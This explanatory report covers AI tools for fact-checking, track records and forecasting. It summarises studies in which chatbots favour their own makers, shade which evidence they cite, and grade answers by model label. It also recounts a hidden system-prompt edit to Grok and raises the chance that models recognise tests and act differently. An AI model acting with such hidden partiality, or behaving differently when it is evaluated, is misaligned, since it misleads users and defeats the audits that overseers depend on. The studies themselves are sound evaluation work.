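| Rhetoric highlighting | 600 sentences an hour, 5,000 tokens each | At least $1 per hour of reading, perhaps tens or hundreds |
| Track records | Hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, thousands of tokens each | From cents to hundreds of dollars per public figure |

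These are rough guesses. Forethought thinks the true number of tokens per post is probably between 100 and 10,000. The number of readers who share the cost matters most. A ten-cent note on a post with 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader, but few people would pay several dollars an hour to have their private reading checked.

Forethought expects more trouble from people than from technology, and it acknowledges several weaknesses in track records. One is that predictions can be vague. A mayor who says a new road will "transform" traffic can claim success after almost any result. Forethought suggests averaging a prediction's scores across its plausible meanings, which gives some power to whoever decides how plausible each meaning is.

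Another problem is that people disagree about what is true. Forethought's best guess is that these systems should let users choose the sources they trust, or mark a subject as controversial. But if users choose their own sources, two residents could see opposite records for the same mayor.

People could also game the ratings by making only dull claims or by deleting statements that look bad in hindsight. Someone who predicts only near-certainties, for example, will have an excellent Brier score without telling anyone anything useful. Forethought would therefore also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It expects a tool that rates people to face threats of lawsuits, and thinks an open method would help defend it. People with poor records would also have a motive to discredit the tool or set up a rival.

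The last weak point is that most people won't look for such tools. Goldhaber and Sourbut also think uptake is plausibly the biggest challenge. Both pairs of proposals therefore rely on building the tools into websites, browsers and chatbots that people already use.

Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence. If a lie is likely to damage the liar's record, fewer people will lie, so a town could become better informed even if few residents use the tools. But this prediction depends on enough people trusting the ratings for a bad rating to harm the person rated.

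### Changing only the name

Testers can use a flip test to look for bias in a checker without knowing the right answers. They swap the party or company in an otherwise identical case. For example, they can ask a chatbot to assess a spending plan many times, sometimes naming one party as its author and sometimes the other. If the assessments differ on average, the party's name has affected them, whether or not the plan is good. The test can't detect errors that affect both sides equally, so a chatbot that misstates the plan's cost in the same way every time would pass.

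Developers have published tests of political bias in their own models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a chatbot treats opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. These are all older models.

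Claude did the grading, so Anthropic was using its own product to judge itself and its rivals. Claude put two rivals slightly ahead, which is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a second check, in which GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The score therefore depends partly on what the grader counts as fair.

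OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead tests how bias changes when questions are slanted or emotionally charged. OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. By the company's own measure, GPT-5 was 30% less biased than the models before it.

Even-handedness also differs from accuracy. Equal treatment is a reasonable goal on questions of values, but if one party's claim about a budget is true and the other's is false, a good checker should treat the claims differently.

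Outside researchers have tested whether chatbots favour the companies that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years, and mentioned in passing that the user was thinking of investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude also favoured Anthropic in a second test, where the company appeared only as a tag on someone else's post. This makes it less likely that Claude favoured Anthropic in the first test only because it took the question to be partly about the company named.

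The bias can also affect which evidence a user sees. In another test, a user with an interesting job had an offer of a better-paid but duller one at another company. The user asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that people can reshape a dull job into a better one. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real and relevant, so a fact-checker would find no error in an answer whether or not it mentioned the paper.

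When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers. The other models almost never did, though not all of them had a bias to disclose. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude and so were more likely to find its faults.

The researchers also tested AI systems as graders, which matters because many evaluations now rely on them. One AI had written four answers to each question, and the researchers labelled the answers at random with the names of four different models. A fair grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent picked answers labelled as Claude's Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent showed no preference for its own company's label on the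 proofs but did on a set of everyday requests. Telling both agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed their bias on those requests.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and had other AI models score how favourable each response was. Some models are more favourable to every company and some scandals are milder than others, so they adjusted for both when measuring how much more favourable a company's models were to their own maker.

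Suppose one company's models score 0.60 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on other stories, while other companies' models score 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets. The company's partiality is then roughly (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15.

| Company | Partiality towards itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear effect |

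A score of 1 would mean that a model always praised its maker and always condemned the others, so even 0.148 is a noticeable slant. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies that showed the effect. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising a test and behave differently in one.

In both studies, Google's models didn't favour Google and Anthropic's models favoured Anthropic. The results differed for OpenAI, whose models were neutral about investments and jobs but slightly protective of the company when the subject was a scandal. Passing one flip test is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass another.

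### Letting events decide

Forecasting is a firmer test because the AI has to answer before the outcome exists. The AI can't have memorised the outcome, and its owner can't adjust the outcome to match the AI's answer.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and the ten best AI forecasting bots. Each team pooled its forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

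| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals are still better (p = 0.935), but four of the ten still beat every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* comes to a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting contests. In July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the superforecasters last made predictions for this comparison in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

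Adding more bots made the Metaculus team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. The weaker bots' mistakes evidently didn't differ enough to make up for their lack of skill.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI makes human forecasters better by having 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. People whose assistant gave forecasting advice were 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no predictions. Surprisingly, this held even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events usually happen. Without one question that had extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, which is closer to what one would expect.

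The same experiment tested whether shared advice made the crowd's combined forecast worse, and found no consistent sign that it did. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites other research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd. Both results are consistent with the diversity prediction theorem.

An average can also hide large differences between users. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 77 people, in teams of three, forecast real events with or without AI. Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better and always answering 50% would score 25.

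| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |

The average for all 42 AI users works out at about 13.6, only slightly better than for people without AI and much worse than for the AI alone. People who used the AI to confirm a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Those who reasoned with it did very well and also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's point of view.

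The groups were tiny, and Ming did not assign people to a way of working, so the people who did well might have done so however they used the AI. Teammates also influenced each other, so the 77 forecasters provide less evidence than 77 independent ones would. In a side study, 30 people used a weaker model that asked questions and withheld answers. A somewhat larger share of them reasoned back and forth (30%, compared with 21%), but they rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

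An AI's good forecasting record is little evidence that it would summarise a planning dispute fairly or admit a conflict of interest. Forethought also notes that if people trusted an AI forecaster enough, its predictions could change the events it predicts, for example by causing a bank run.

### Who controls the answers?

A chatbot's owner can change what it tells millions of people by editing a few lines of its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to exclude sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The statement doesn't establish that Musk wanted the change, but it shows that a few words, invisible in the answers, could remove one side of a political argument from what users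 saw.

An owner's views can also matter without such an edit. One of the news stories in Finke and Casper's test reported that Grok had looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The researchers gave this story to a later version, Grok 4.3, and asked how a user should respond. It advised "No changes needed" and called the behaviour a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. The researchers chose this reply as an extreme example.

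Partiality towards a company may not be deliberate. Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the company intended it, the company caused it by accident (for instance by training on its employees' writing), or the model developed the tendency by itself. They can't tell from their data which is correct, and the effect on a user is the same.

Governments can apply pressure too. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test of political bias as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against "woke AI". Publishing a test is a reasonable response, but a government that can punish companies for biased answers also gains influence over what counts as bias.

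People who don't control a chatbot can try to influence it through the web pages it searches or learns from. A lobby group could publish the same false claim on fifty websites with different names, so that an AI appears to find fifty independent sources. Provenance tracing is meant to counter this by showing that all fifty lead back to one author. It would fail if the group hid the connection between the sites well. Goldhaber and Sourbut acknowledge that people could also corrupt the tracing record by leaving out sources or pointing to the wrong ones.

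### Do good and bad starts reinforce themselves?

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that early choices about these tools could have lasting effects. People with good information and good ways of reasoning can recognise and adopt better tools, and Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example. Bad information and bad ways of reasoning make it harder for people to tell what would help, and here Forethought's example is cults that cut members off from critical friends and family.

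AI could strengthen both patterns. Later models are trained on what earlier models wrote, whether accurate or inaccurate. Early chatbots also shape what users expect and will pay for. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre or biased tool wins trust early and keeps it by recommending itself over its rivals.

Two forces work against this. Deceiving a whole society has usually taken many willing helpers, and people who notice they are being misled look for other sources. Forethought thinks AI may weaken both, because it can replace the helpers and change things faster than people adapt. The argument is plausible, but its historical examples are ones where the pattern held, so they don't show how often societies recover. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust an unreliable AI only when they got quick feedback, which suggests that recovery requires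 it.

One objection to the more hopeful scenario is that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and may improve least where people most need wisdom, as in philosophy or long-term strategy. If so, AI could make the world change faster without making people much better at deciding how to respond. Persuasion also gives quick feedback, since developers can see at once whether users liked an answer.

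Forethought accepts much of this. It expects forecasting tools to improve without serious trouble, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. It worries most about tools for conceptual work, where people can't easily tell an explanation that clarifies a problem from one that merely satisfies them. The Metaculus results weaken the objection a little, because forecasting elections or wars takes judgement, and the bots caught up in about a year. But those questions had answers within months. A council that asks an AI whether a housing plan will be good for the town in 2050 has no similar track record by which to judge the answer.

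### Openness, rivals and audits

Forethought's main remedy is openness. If a checker's makers publish its instructions, sources and scoring rules, outsiders can trace a disputed verdict and see where it went wrong. Publishing system prompts would make edits like the one to Grok easy to spot. Openness helps less with bias that comes from training, because that bias isn't written in the instructions. In the models Betley and colleagues tested, even summaries of the models' reasoning often showed no sign of the bias. Publishing a scoring rule also makes it easier to game.

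Goldhaber and Sourbut prefer several checkers to one. They suggest authorities, similar to public libraries, that each maintain a record of claims and let anyone endorse or criticise it through open interfaces. No single owner could then decide what counts as true. Finke and Casper likewise advise journalists and researchers to use AI from more than one company, or none, on politically sensitive subjects. Using several checkers should work well against favouritism because, if companies' models favour any company, each favours a different one. It works less well against mistakes that models share, and people may pick the checker that agrees with them.

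Outside audits can find what can't be learned from users or published rules. They can cost less than building the tools, so Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives than AI companies should concentrate on them. Audits also need checking, because AI models do much of the grading. Finke and Casper used judges from several companies and didn't tell them which model had written each response. They also tested whether the judges favoured their own makers, and found that they did not. Auditors have to repeat their tests, since a company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight.

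Small biases take many more answers to detect than large ones. In the job test, Claude cited a paper in 50% of one set of answers and 15% of the other. A tester would need roughly 25 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. To detect a gap between 50% and 45% with the same probability, the tester would need about 1,600 of each. A council clerk could run the smaller test in an afternoon, but the larger one needs automation.
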